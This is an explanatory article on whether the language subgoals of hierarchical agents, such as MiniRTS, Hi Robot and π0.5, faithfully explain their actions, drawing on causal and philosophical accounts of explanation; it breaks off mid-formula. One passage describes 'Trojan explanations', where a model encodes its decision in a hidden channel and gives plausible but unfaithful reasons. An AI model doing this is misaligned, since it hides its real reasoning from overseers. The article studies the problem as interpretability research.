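# Whether the natural-language instructions of hierarchical agents faithfully explain their behaviour

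## How agents that instruct themselves in words are built

A hierarchical agent is an artificial agent in which one part chooses a subgoal and another part carries it out. In some of these agents, the first part, the instructor, receives a description of the situation and writes the subgoal as an instruction in ordinary language, such as "build a spearman". The second part, the executor, turns the instruction into game moves, motor commands or calls to software. Because people can read the instructions, many designers offer them as an account of what the agent is doing.

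Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, give a compact notation for the design. They write *o* for the observation, *m* for the message and *a* for the action. The instructor is a probability distribution I(m | o) over messages, given the observation. The executor is a distribution E(a | m, o) over actions, given the message and the observation. At each step the agent draws a message from I and then an action from E, so its overall chance of taking action *a* in situation *o* is a sum over every message the instructor might have written:

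P(a | o) = Σₘ I(m | o) · E(a | m, o)

Both factors include the observation because the executor receives it as well as the message. Jacob and colleagues call such agents "latent language policies". The message is latent in the sense that it is an intermediate step towards a goal, such as winning a game or clearing a table, and the task itself doesn't require it.

### Why the subgoals are words

Engineers split agents in two because long tasks are hard to learn in one piece. A strategy game takes thousands of small actions, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which of them mattered. An upper part that chooses among subgoals, each lasting many steps, has far fewer choices to learn. But a good set of subgoals is hard to find. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) write in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* that designing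 subgoals by hand takes expert knowledge of each new domain, and that learning them from the final reward alone can make the hierarchy collapse into a single action.

Language provides a large, ready-made set of subgoals. Because it is compositional, familiar words can form new sentences, so an executor that has learned from "build 2 archers" and "make a dragon" may also be able to follow "build 2 dragons". A sentence can also leave irrelevant details unspecified. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that countless arrangements of objects satisfy "red ball in front of blue cube", whereas a goal given as a single target state fixes one arrangement. Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, observe that instructions are also easy to collect,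 since people need no training to produce them. They concede that language is a "lossy channel", and that a description of what an agent did omits much of the visual and physical detail.

Designers can also build these agents without using words. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) contrasts a robot system that passes language subgoals to its executor with Figure AI's Helix, which passes a continuous vector. A further reason to choose language is that people can read the subgoals, unlike the vector.

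### The running example: MiniRTS

The agent built by Hu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research is the clearest example of this design. It plays a small real-time strategy game, now known as MiniRTS after the framework it was built on. Two sides start on a random map of 32 by 32 cells, and enemy units are hidden wherever the player has no view. Peasants mine minerals and put up buildings, which produce soldiers, and the aim is to destroy the opponent's town centre. Soldiers follow a rock-paper-scissors rule: spearmen are effective against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen. Archers counter dragons. A good player therefore scouts what the enemy is building and trains the unit that beats it, so an order to build a spearman makes most sense as a response to cavalry.

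To collect training data, the researchers had pairs of people play 5,392 games against rule-based opponents. One person, the instructor, typed orders in free text and could not control the units. The other moved the units and was supposed to carry out the orders rather than try to win. Both saw the same game state, which matters because the state alone may suggest the next move. The instructor could warn a partner who strayed from the orders, and the researchers ran scripts on newcomers' games to check, for example, that an order for a barracks led to the matching action.

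These games yielded 76,045 instructions, of which 50,669 are distinct. A game has about 14 instructions, and each instruction corresponds to roughly seven low-level actions. The most frequent instruction is "Attack.", which occurs 527 times. Others contain a condition ("If attacked retreat south") or a quantifier ("Send all but 1 peasant to mine").

Two neural networks then learned the two roles. The best-performing instructor scores the 500 most frequent human instructions against the current game state and either picks one or keeps the current instruction, rather than composing its own. The executor takes the game state and the last five instructions as input. For each of the player's units, it chooses one of seven action types, such as move, attack or gather, and then a target for that action.

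Hu and colleagues tested this agent against a network that imitated the human moves directly, without instructions. The agent with instructions won 57.9% of the games, lost 30.5% and drew the rest. The instruction-free network won 41.2% and lost 40.7% of its games against itself.

The win rate depends on how the executor encodes the instruction. One variant represented each instruction as an arbitrary symbol, so that "build 2 archers" and "build 3 archers" had nothing in common, and its win rate was 49.6%. Encoding the words without their order gave 54.2%. So part of the gain comes from having subgoals of any kind, and a further part from the structure of the sentences. Win rates measure how useful the instructions are for playing the game, but they do not establish whether a human reader who takes the instructions at face value will understand the play. The variant with arbitrary symbols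 beat the instruction-free network even though its executor had no access to the words.

### Two ways of training

Hu and colleagues trained both networks by behaviour cloning, which means training a model to imitate recorded human choices. The model receives a situation that a person faced, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make that person's choice more probable. For a two-part agent the procedure maximises, over all recorded examples, the sum of

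log I(m | o) + log E(a | m, o)

The instructor's term is high when the instructor model gives high probability to what the human instructor wrote in that position. The executor's term is high when the executor model gives high probability to what the human executor did under that instruction. Because people supplied both the instructions and the actions, the agent starts out with the human link between them. Imitation also limits the agent to roughly the skill of the people it copies.

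Reinforcement learning scores the outcome of an agent's actions and makes the choices that preceded high scores more likely. Jacob and colleagues used it to further train both parts of a behaviour-cloned MiniRTS agent, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The agent's win rate against a pool of rule-based opponents rose from 30.3% to 65.7%. Because the reward depends only on the result of the game, the two parts can come to use words in ways that no human player would recognise, a change known as semantic drift.

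A different reward can keep the words of an instruction tied to their ordinary meaning. The agent of Jiang and colleagues pushes coloured objects around a simulated scene, and its executor also learns by reinforcement learning. But the executor gets its reward when an automatic check finds that the instruction has become true of the scene, so the reward depends on what the sentence ordinarily means. The instructor trains separately and gets its reward from the larger task, such as sorting the objects or arranging them by colour.

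### Later designs

Ahuja and colleagues, at DeepMind, combined the two methods to train an instructor for a frozen executor. They first cloned the executor from people who were following instructions, then kept its parameters fixed while the instructor trained. Their agent moves through a 3D simulation and has to reach a golden apple behind a gate, which opens when the agent places an object of the right colour on a sensor. The instructor, which issued a command every eight time steps, was trained both to match what human instructors had written and to earn the reward for the apple. With either objective alone, the agent learned none of the four tasks in the training time it had.

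Freezing the executor stops it and the instructor from developing a private code, because only commands that a human-trained executor can follow will get results. Reward still shapes which of these commands the instructor issues. For example, "Drop it" was noticeably more common in the hard versions of the tasks, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that such commands may correct the executor's errors.

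Robotics researchers have used the same division with much larger models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs movements of a robot or car. On its own, a VLA typically handles short commands but struggles with long or conditional requests, so Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, put a planner above one. The planner, a vision-language model, receives camera images and a request such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" and writes a short command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The VLA receives the images, the positions of the robot's joints and the short command in place of the user's request. The planner writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user speaks.

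A human evaluator, who did not know which system was running, marked each command as correct if it fitted both the user's request and the scene. On this measure, Hi Robot averaged over 40% higher than the same executor with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its planner. The measure does not cover whether the robot's movements matched the commands, and the evidence on that is more informal. Shi and colleagues report that the executor carried out commands almost without fault when an expert human wrote them.

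Physical Intelligence, the company behind Hi Robot, has since built the planning step into its VLAs. The model in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) first predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then the next short stretch of movement. Robots using it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. π0.5 is still widely used as a base for further training, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a report on a robotics competition entry.

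*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor, in which either a trained planner or a person coaching the robot step by step can supply the subtask. The executor receives the subtask along with the overall task and several other inputs. The researchers can later train the planner on the coach's sentences. A robot that needed a person to talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer can then do the job by following its own instructions.

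In software, both parts can be language models. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this arrangement, describes a main agent that splits a task and hands the pieces to sub-agents, and it names the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among those that support it. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on a system of personal agents, calls the interface between the two "fundamentally a prompt". Some researchers train the delegating model by reinforcement learning. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model this way to divide problems and write subtasks for other language models. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* (2026) sets an intermediate objective, breaks it into subtasks that depend on one another, and assigns each to an executor from a pool.

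The MiniRTS executor has all the game state that the instructor has, whereas a sub-agent works in its own context and so depends far more on what the instruction contains. Because the sub-agent is itself a language model, it can also interpret a vague instruction in more than one way. The main agent in *SemaClaw* receives the sub-agent's result but not the reasoning that led to it.

Some systems have no separate executor. A single model writes text and then produces its action with that text among its inputs. Language models that write out reasoning steps before an answer, a practice called chain-of-thought, work this way, and so do robot and driving models that write a plan before they move. π0.5 is a borderline case, since one model both writes the subtask and produces the movements, and Black and colleagues liken their method to chain-of-thought. They factor the model's output into the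 probability of a subtask given the observation and the overall task (corresponding to I), times the probability of the movements given the observation and the subtask (corresponding to E).

A model that writes before it acts is not, strictly speaking, a two-part agent. It belongs with the others because the same question applies to it, whether the words help to produce the action. It also appears to be the kind of system researchers have tested most.

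### The claim that the words make the agent interpretable

Designers often cite readability as a merit of these systems. Jacob and colleagues write that latent language policies promise an "interpretable interface between planning and control", and Ahuja and colleagues write that the frozen executor "adds interpretability to the agent's behavior". Robotics researchers still make this claim. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) credits language planners with making "high-level decisions interpretable".

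Jiang and colleagues made the claim of interpretability most directly in 2019. They wrote that high-level policies that issue instructions are "human-interpretable as the actions correspond to language instructions", and that this makes failures easier to recognise and diagnose. A person can read the instructions, but they help to diagnose a failure only if they influenced what the agent did next.

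## Deciding what the instruction is supposed to explain

"The instruction explains the behaviour" can mean that the instruction describes what the executor does, that it causes what the executor does through the meaning of its words, or that it states why the instructor chose this course rather than another. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

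In MiniRTS, an instructor might order "build a spearman" when enemy cavalry is in view, and the executor then trains one. The instruction describes that action correctly but may not have caused it. The executor can see the cavalry too, and it learned from people who saw the same game state as their instructors. If it had learned to answer cavalry with spearmen, it would have trained one whatever the instruction. Hu and colleagues noticed that their executor sometimes acted without any instruction. They attribute this partly to the people it imitated, some of whom did the same, and partly to a failure to learn how actions depend on instructions.

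Even if the instruction did produce the spearman, nothing in it refers to cavalry. The instructor's choice could have depended on enemy cavalry, because its inputs include a running average of how many enemy units of each type have come into view. But it might equally have depended on the barracks that was already standing, or on how often human players typed this order at that stage of a game. A reader who knows that spearmen beat cavalry will assume that cavalry was the reason, probably without noticing.

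The instruction does give a more limited reason. If the agent puts up a barracks and someone asks why, "to build a spearman" is a fair answer, since the subgoal accounts for the smaller steps towards it. But it doesn't explain why the agent had that subgoal.

An instruction can also cause behaviour it does not describe. Hu and colleagues report that their instructor sometimes issued instructions to attack with a unit the agent did not have, and that the agent then played poorly. The executor could not have carried out such an instruction, but the instruction may well have affected what it did.

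In the previous section's notation, checking a description means comparing the message *m* with the action *a* that followed. The causal claim concerns whether the executor, E(a | m, o), would act differently if *m* changed while the observation *o* stayed the same. The claim about reasons concerns which parts of *o* affected the instructor's, I(m | o), choice of message.

### What a causal account adds to a description

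A description is right if it fits the behaviour. A causal account must also say what would have happened had the cause been different. The philosopher Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, builds a theory of explanation on this requirement. One of his examples is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire, whose strength is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the right value for the wire as it is. It also gives the value for a wire with twice the charge, or for a point twice as far away, and it shows that copper and iron wires with the same charge would have the same field. Woodward calls these answers to "what if things had been different" questions, and he holds that supplying a range of them is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something.

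One event can depend on another without being caused by it. When atmospheric pressure falls, the reading on a barometer drops and a storm follows. In a sense the storm depends on the reading, since without the low reading there would probably have been no storm. But nobody can prevent a storm by adjusting the dial. Woodward therefore asks what would happen if an intervention changed the supposed cause. The intervention must be entirely responsible for that change, it must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause, if at all, and it must not be correlated with anything else that influences the outcome.

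The agent in MiniRTS has the same structure as the weather example. The cavalry affect the instructor, which writes "build a spearman", and they also affect the executor directly. The instruction and the action could therefore be correlated across many games even if neither influenced the other. Comparing recorded games in which the instructor wrote "build a spearman" with games in which it wrote "make a dragon" will not show whether the instruction influences the action, because the instructor wrote those instructions in different situations and the executor could see the difference. Replacing the instruction while leaving the game state unchanged, and choosing the replacement without regard to that state, comes much closer to an intervention. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that controlled experiments in general are attempts to approximate such interventions.

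How long a pattern has held is a poor guide to whether it will survive the relevant intervention. Woodward's example is the generalisation that all the coins in his pocket are dimes. It stays true whatever the weather, but adding a penny would make it false, because the penny would not turn into a dime. Similarly, instructions and actions may match across thousands of maps and opponents and stop matching the first time somebody edits an instruction.

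Woodward limits his account to general patterns, because single events raise extra difficulties when more than one cause would have been enough. Suppose an executor sees cavalry and is also ordered to train a spearman, and either would be enough to make it train one. Replacing the order in that position would not change the action, yet the executor may follow its orders in many other positions. It is therefore easier to show that an executor's actions depend on its instructions in general than that one instruction caused one action, but a user who wants an explanation of a particular mistake needs the second kind of claim.

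On Woodward's approach, the words of an instruction can be causes of an agent's behaviour even though the numbers inside the network are causes too. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) points out that high-level factors can pass Woodward's test just as well as fine-grained physical ones. Franklin-Hall also argues that the early versions of the theory cannot show that a high-level explanation is ever the better one. An explanation in terms of words can therefore be causal, but the reasons for preferring it to one in terms of network activity have to come from outside the theory, such as the fact that people can read it.

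### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers had a similar dispute about people. Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963 in reaction to a widely accepted doctrine that a person's reasons cannot cause their actions, as he recalls in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). His argument depends on the point that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without that being the reason why they did it, which Speaks (2004) quotes in full in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A man may have promised to visit his aunt, and visit her, but go because he wants to borrow money. The promise justifies the visit but does not explain it. For Davidson, a reason explains an action only if the person acted because of it, and he could see no good way to account for this "because" other than as a causal relation.

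The instructor may not have ordered a spearman because of the enemy's cavalry, even though the cavalry are an excellent reason to build one. Anyone who knows the rules of the game could justify the order without examining the instructor. Even if the instructor orders spearmen nearly every time cavalry are present, it might be responding to something else, such as the enemy's stable, the building that produces them.

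Some philosophers reject Davidson's causal view. A 2007 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view as dominant, but Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks its opponents have met Davidson's challenge in more than one way. Capraru still defends the view on other grounds, arguing that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be a staggering coincidence if reasons had no influence on actions. The outcome of this debate does not affect the case of MiniRTS, because both sides can accept that a justification may be sound and still not be the agent's own.

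For Davidson, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards some kind of action and a belief that one's action is of that kind. It is hard to say whether a neural network has attitudes and beliefs, but judging instructions requires only a weaker notion of a reason. The instructor's reason can be any features of the situation that would have changed the instruction if they had been different. A claim about the instructor's reason is then a causal claim, and Woodward's standard applies to it. If the cavalry were the reason for an order, replacing them with dragons should change it to an order for archers.

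Davidson also found a gap in his own account. He later described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, but he never chose to make it. To explain an action, a belief and desire must therefore cause it "in the right way", and Speaks notes how difficult it is to say what that means.

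The causal claim includes "through its meaning" because a corresponding problem can arise for an executor. Before the MiniRTS executor picks actions for individual units, a separate component looks at the game state and the current instruction and decides whether all the units should carry on with what they were doing. Any new order could make that component more likely to choose a change, and the executor might then train a spearman because of the cavalry on the map. Deleting the order would prevent the spearman, so the order would be a cause, but "make a dragon" would have had the same effect. Hu and colleagues did not report that this happens, and the variants they compared suggest that word meanings have some influence on the executor. Because it could happen, though, a test that deletes the instruction establishes less than one that changes what it says.

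### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides terms for part of this problem by separating two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the model's decision. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will probably produce explanations that sound sensible, but they may have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

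Behaviour cloning similarly trains an instructor on orders that people wrote, so its instructions are likely to be plausible. When Hu and colleagues watched their agent play, they found that most instructions were "both generated and executed as humans plausibly would". This observation is evidence of plausibility, but it doesn't establish whether the instructions faithfully explain the agent's behaviour.

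Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They therefore argue that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and cannot be evidence of faithfulness, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also argue that no one should accept a model as "inherently interpretable" because of its design without testing that claim. Designers make essentially the same claim for agents with readable instructions.

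Another of their rules is that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights the words on which it supposedly based its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its decision.

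In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg examine a design that closely resembles an instructor and an executor. A selector picks out some words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had regarded the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else. The MiniRTS executor and the robot executors described earlier don't meet even this condition, because they also receive the game state or camera images.

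The condition is too weak in any case. A selector could decide on the answer itself and pass it on in code, for instance by selecting words near the beginning of the text for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it was possible in practice, they trained a separate network to guess a model's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On a set of news articles where chance would give 25%, its accuracy was between 35% and 42% for the three models tested. As they note, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the code, but it shows that a code was available and that nothing in the design ruled it out.

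Their other case bears on the claim about reasons. In an invented film review, the writer enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was "only disappointed that it's so short". The selector has learned that the word "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as "negative". It has also learned to select the kinds of words that people select to justify a verdict, and people avoid citing a country. It therefore passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". The word "disappointed" caused the predictor's answer through its ordinary meaning, but the selector's decision was based on "Iran" and would have flipped had the film been about Hawaii. Training on human orders similarly pushes an instructor to produce words that people would find acceptable, whatever its choice depended on.

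Jacovi and Goldberg trace these failures to readers, who add beliefs and goals to a chain of causes. For example, people see that a translation program always makes doctors male and conclude that it "believes" doctors are men. A faithful explanation can mislead if the intention readers assign to it does not match how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg call explanations that avoid this "aligned". *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the related point that evidence about a model has no meaning until someone interprets it, and that assigning intentions can make the interpretation more convincing without making it more faithful. With "build a spearman", the reader adds the idea of a commander who has spotted cavalry and means to counter them.

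An explanation can be useful without being perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue in their earlier paper that an explanation is always an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is. An explanation might be faithful enough for one model or task but not another. It might also be faithful for only some kinds of input, which a single verdict on the whole agent would hide. For example, the same executor might depend heavily on orders to build, where there are many options, and hardly at all on orders to attack, because its soldiers would probably attack a nearby enemy anyway.

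### Explanations written from behaviour alone

Some systems explain an agent's behaviour in words without access to its inner workings, which shows that a description can be detailed without making any claim about what caused the behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, record the situations an agent meets and the actions it takes, then train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to reproduce those choices. For any situation, the researchers can read off the questions that led to the action. A language model then turns this list into an explanation in ordinary prose.

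Their main test is a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a building, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, and others explored every room first. The cases of interest are those where both strategies call for the same next step. In these cases, for agents that explored first, explanations based on the decision tree named the right strategy 90% of the time but the immediate goal only 35% of the time. When the language model received a sample of the agent's past situations and actions instead of the tree, or no information about its behaviour, it never named the right strategy, because it assumed the agent was carrying out rescues rather than exploring. A human expert scored the explanations, and each figure is based on 20 examples.

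Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with an explanation based on the decision tree as with no explanation, and about fourteen times as high as with one based on sampled behaviour. This suggests that explanations based on sampled behaviour made predictions worse than having no explanation. Yet participants did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the others. Some recognised that an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also could not identify the false statements that the language model had made up.

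In the 2025 study, participants predicted about equally well with the system's explanations as with a human expert's, but preferred the expert's. Their preferences therefore did not track how well an explanation helped them to predict. This is a problem for studies that measure only preference, such as the 2025 study's predecessor, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023). In that study, Zhang, Guo and colleagues had 32 participants choose the more helpful of two explanations, and found that they liked the system's at least as much as a human expert's.

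Neither study measured whether its explanations were faithful to a trained agent's own decision process. The 2023 paper says that the agent "may" have reasoned with the rules in the tree, because the tree approximates the agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its explanations are not guaranteed to represent the actual decision process.

An older method comes closer to hierarchical agents because it reuses instructions. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated rocket that has to land on the moon. During training, an expert signals "fall to the left", "fall straight down" or "fall to the right". The system takes the attempts that earned the most reward, assuming that the rocket was more likely to be obeying the expert in those, and sorts the rocket's movements into eight groups. Each group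 gets the average of the signals that accompanied it. To explain what the rocket is about to do, the system simulates the next 60 steps, finds the group that the movement belongs to and displays that group's signal. The expert's words therefore label a flight that the system has already worked out, and they do not steer it.

Nine students watched the first part of 20 recorded flights and guessed where the rocket would land. Five saw the explanations and four did not. The groups' guesses differed significantly on only two flights. In one, the rocket fell straight at first and then swerved right. The display had pointed firmly right, and the students who saw it guessed better. In the other, the rocket drifted gently left while the display stayed near the centre, and the students who saw it guessed worse because they took it to mean the rocket would fall straight down. With nine people and 20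 comparisons, two significant results are weak evidence about whether the method helps overall.

Fukuchi and colleagues blame the misleading flight on the way the method divided up the movements. The simulation used the game's own engine to eliminate uncertainty about how the rocket would move. But most of the eight groups covered movements to the right, so the system could not finely distinguish movements to the left and displayed something close to "straight down". An instructor that chooses from a fixed list of 500 sentences faces a similar limit, because even the closest available sentence may describe what follows poorly.

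### Whether prediction is enough

There is a good case that descriptions of this kind are all most users need. Someone working beside a robot, for example, wants to know which way its arm is about to swing. Fukuchi and colleagues say their method serves this purpose, because people who share a task must know what their partners will do if they are to avoid dangerous misunderstandings and divide up the work. Zhang and colleagues add that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be *useful*", and that people already rely on such explanations when they attribute wants and beliefs to other people, their pets and their robots. These explanations may be wrong about what goes on inside, but they still let people plan.

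The barometer also supports this view, because it helps a sailor predict the weather without influencing it. An instruction that appears before the action is likewise a forecast, and anyone can check it seconds later against what the agent does. If a robot has picked up a plate all thousand times that the instruction "pick up the plate" appeared, a person in the kitchen has good grounds for expecting it to do so the next time. A causal account of the robot's behaviour would be difficult to obtain, perhaps impossible, and of no use to that person.

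This argument is sound as long as the conditions that produced the track record continue. A barometer in a pressurised cabin no longer forecasts storms, because the air pressure inside doesn't follow the weather outside. Similarly, if a MiniRTS executor has been responding to the enemy's units, its instructions will forecast its actions well until somebody replaces the instructor or types an order by hand. If the new order calls for archers, the executor may go on training spearmen. The forecast then fails just when a person tries to use the instruction to control the agent, which is also when a mistake is likely to do the most harm. The language model in the rescue study had a similar weakness. It assumed that agents would rescue, so its explanations were mostly correct for agents that did but, when the next step fitted both strategies, never correct for agents that explored first.

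To repair an agent, engineers need to know whether its instructions cause its behaviour. Suppose an agent keeps building spearmen against swordmen, which beat spearmen. If the executor is following the instructor's orders, the engineers should retrain the instructor. If the executor chooses units itself and the orders merely happen to match its choices, a better instructor will change nothing. Recorded games may look the same in both cases. So when Jiang and colleagues wrote that readable instructions make failures easier to diagnose, they committed themselves to the claim that the instructions cause the behaviour, whether or not they had tested it.

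Assigning blame raises the same difficulty, and often also depends on the claim about reasons. In the robot system π0.7, a person can coach the robot by supplying the subtasks. If the robot breaks something after the coach tells it to pick up a glass, the coach's responsibility depends in part on whether the robot moved as it did because of those words. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone contesting a decision may want to argue that the model ignored a relevant fact or relied on an improper one. The reviewer in their invented example could not tell from the word "disappointed" that the verdict depended on "Iran". Even being able to predict the predictor's every answer from the selected words would not help, because the disputed choice was made earlier, when the words were selected.

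Users can reasonably treat instructions as forecasts of what the agent will do if they only watch it, the system hasn't changed, the surroundings are familiar, and they find out quickly when an instruction is wrong. They need a record from the designer of how often instructions and actions matched in conditions like their own, including the failures. The designer can provide this without showing that the instructions had any effect on the actions. But if the designer tells users they can correct the agent by editing its instructions, the record doesn't support that claim, because it doesn't show that changing an instruction would change what the agent does.

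## Finding what else drives the executor

Designers can reply that no such experiment is necessary, because the agent's structure guarantees that its instructions are faithful. The instructor forms the plan and passes only a sentence to the executor, so the plan can influence the actions only through that sentence. On this argument, a person who reads the sentence has read everything the executor learned about the plan.

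The argument applies well to Hi Robot, the robot system that takes requests for sandwiches, because its executor receives the planner's short commands instead of the user's request. Suppose one user asks for a vegetarian sandwich and another asks for ham, with the same ingredients in the same positions on the table. If the robot reaches for lettuce in one case and ham in the other, the commands must have caused the difference, because everything else the executor received was the same. We can conclude this without looking inside the network.

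But the argument only identifies the route the plan's influence would have to take. It doesn't establish that the plan had any influence, and it covers only causes the executor can't observe. The executor in Hi Robot receives the camera images, so it might pick up the lettuce because the lettuce is nearest. In π0.7 the argument fails even for the user's request, because the executor receives the overall task along with the current subtask.

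### The causal graph

A causal graph makes the gap easy to see. It has an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first could change the second while everything else in the graph stays fixed. The argument by construction would cover all of an agent's behaviour if the graph were a chain:

scene → instruction → action

The instruction would then be a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause has its effect, and it would mediate everything the scene does to the action. But most executors also observe the scene, which adds an arrow:

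scene → action

This second arrow corresponds to the *o* in E(a | m, o), the notation for the executor. In a pure chain, the executor would be E(a | m). With the second arrow, the instruction might mediate most, a little or none of the scene's effect on the action, and we can't tell which from the graph alone.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state exactly what the chain would require. They study driving models that write out their reasoning in steps and then produce a trajectory, a series of positions for the car to pass through. In their set-up the text has three steps: a description of the scene, a justification for the manoeuvre, and a short decision such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". For a text of *n* steps, they call a model mechanistically faithful if, for every step *k* and every alternative text z′ₖ,

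p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, z<ₖ) = the average of p(a | zₙ), with zₖ₊₁, …, zₙ drawn from p(· | z′ₖ)

The left side is the probability of the trajectory *a* after someone overwrites step *k*. The expression do(zₖ = z′ₖ) denotes this overwriting, an intervention in Woodward's sense. The observation *o* and the earlier steps z<ₖ are unchanged.

On the right, the model writes its remaining steps from the new text. The formula averages p(a | zₙ), the probability of the trajectory given only the final step, over the continuations the model might write. This side includes neither the scene *o* nor the earlier steps, so the two sides can be equal only if these make no further difference once step *k* is in place.

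Foutter and colleagues give the example of overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right". The car must then turn right, with "no residual channel" through which the observation could restore the original course. For an agent that writes a single instruction, the condition reduces to E(a | m, o) = E(a | m) for every scene *o*. The driving models in question receive the observation when they produce the trajectory, so they meet this condition only if they have learned to act as though they didn't.

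An executor that trained a spearman in every situation, whatever the order, would satisfy the equation as written, because neither the scene nor the text would affect its action. Nobody would call that executor faithful, and the right-turn example adds the missing requirement that different text must lead to an appropriately different action.

### What a strict bottleneck would cost

An executor needs to observe its environment because its instructions leave out details it needs to act. "Attack the dragon" doesn't give the dragon's position, and "pick up one piece of lettuce" doesn't specify how far a gripper should open. The instructor in MiniRTS chooses from 500 sentences, while the map has 1,024 cells. Even if each sentence named a different cell, more than half of the cells would have no sentence, and no sentences would be left to specify what to do there.

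Longer instructions would help only up to a point. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, call language "a poor carrier for the precise geometric and dynamical structure" that a robot's movements require. They add that a step such as "first complete subtask 1" applies to many successive stretches of movement, so it contributes little to any one of them.

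Their solution is a model that passes numerical vectors, which it never decodes into text, to the part that generates movements. On two real robots, its average success rate on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than that of π0.5. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the benefit of replacing words with vectors, but they do suggest that engineers have a performance reason to prefer a channel that people can't read.

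The strict condition is more reasonable when it applies only to the choice that the instruction names. "Build a spearman" names a type of unit, so the order should determine the type, while the scene can determine which building produces it and when. Similarly, the example from Foutter and colleagues concerns whether the car turns right, not the exact curve it follows. Even then, some direct influence from the scene is desirable, since a robot told to pick up a glass should stop if someone's hand is in the way. The faithfulness of the explanation depends on how much of the scene's influence on the named choice bypasses the instruction.

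### Dividing the effect between the scene and the words

An invented example shows how to calculate this. Suppose a MiniRTS executor can train either a spearman or an archer. The table gives its chance of training a spearman in each scene under each order.

| | Told "spearman" | Told "archer" |
|---|---|---|
| Facing cavalry | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Facing a dragon | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The instructor always writes "spearman" for cavalry and "archer" for a dragon. In normal play, then, the chance of a spearman is 0.95 with cavalry in view and 0.10 with a dragon in view. Swapping the dragon for cavalry, and letting the instructor react as usual, raises the chance by

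0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

This is the total effect of the scene. The next question, which *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) states plainly, is how much of that effect went through the mediator and how much went other ways. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines both quantities.

The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes but the mediator keeps the value it would have had without the change. Here, cavalry replace the dragon while the order stays at "archer", which is what the instructor writes for a dragon:

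0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65

For the natural indirect effect, the cause stays as it was and the mediator takes the value it would have had if the cause had changed. The executor still faces the dragon, but it receives the order that the instructor would have written for cavalry:

0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

So 0.65 of the effect bypasses the words and 0.20 passes through them, which is a little under a quarter of the total. With o₀ for the dragon scene and o₁ for the cavalry scene, Pearl's general formulas become

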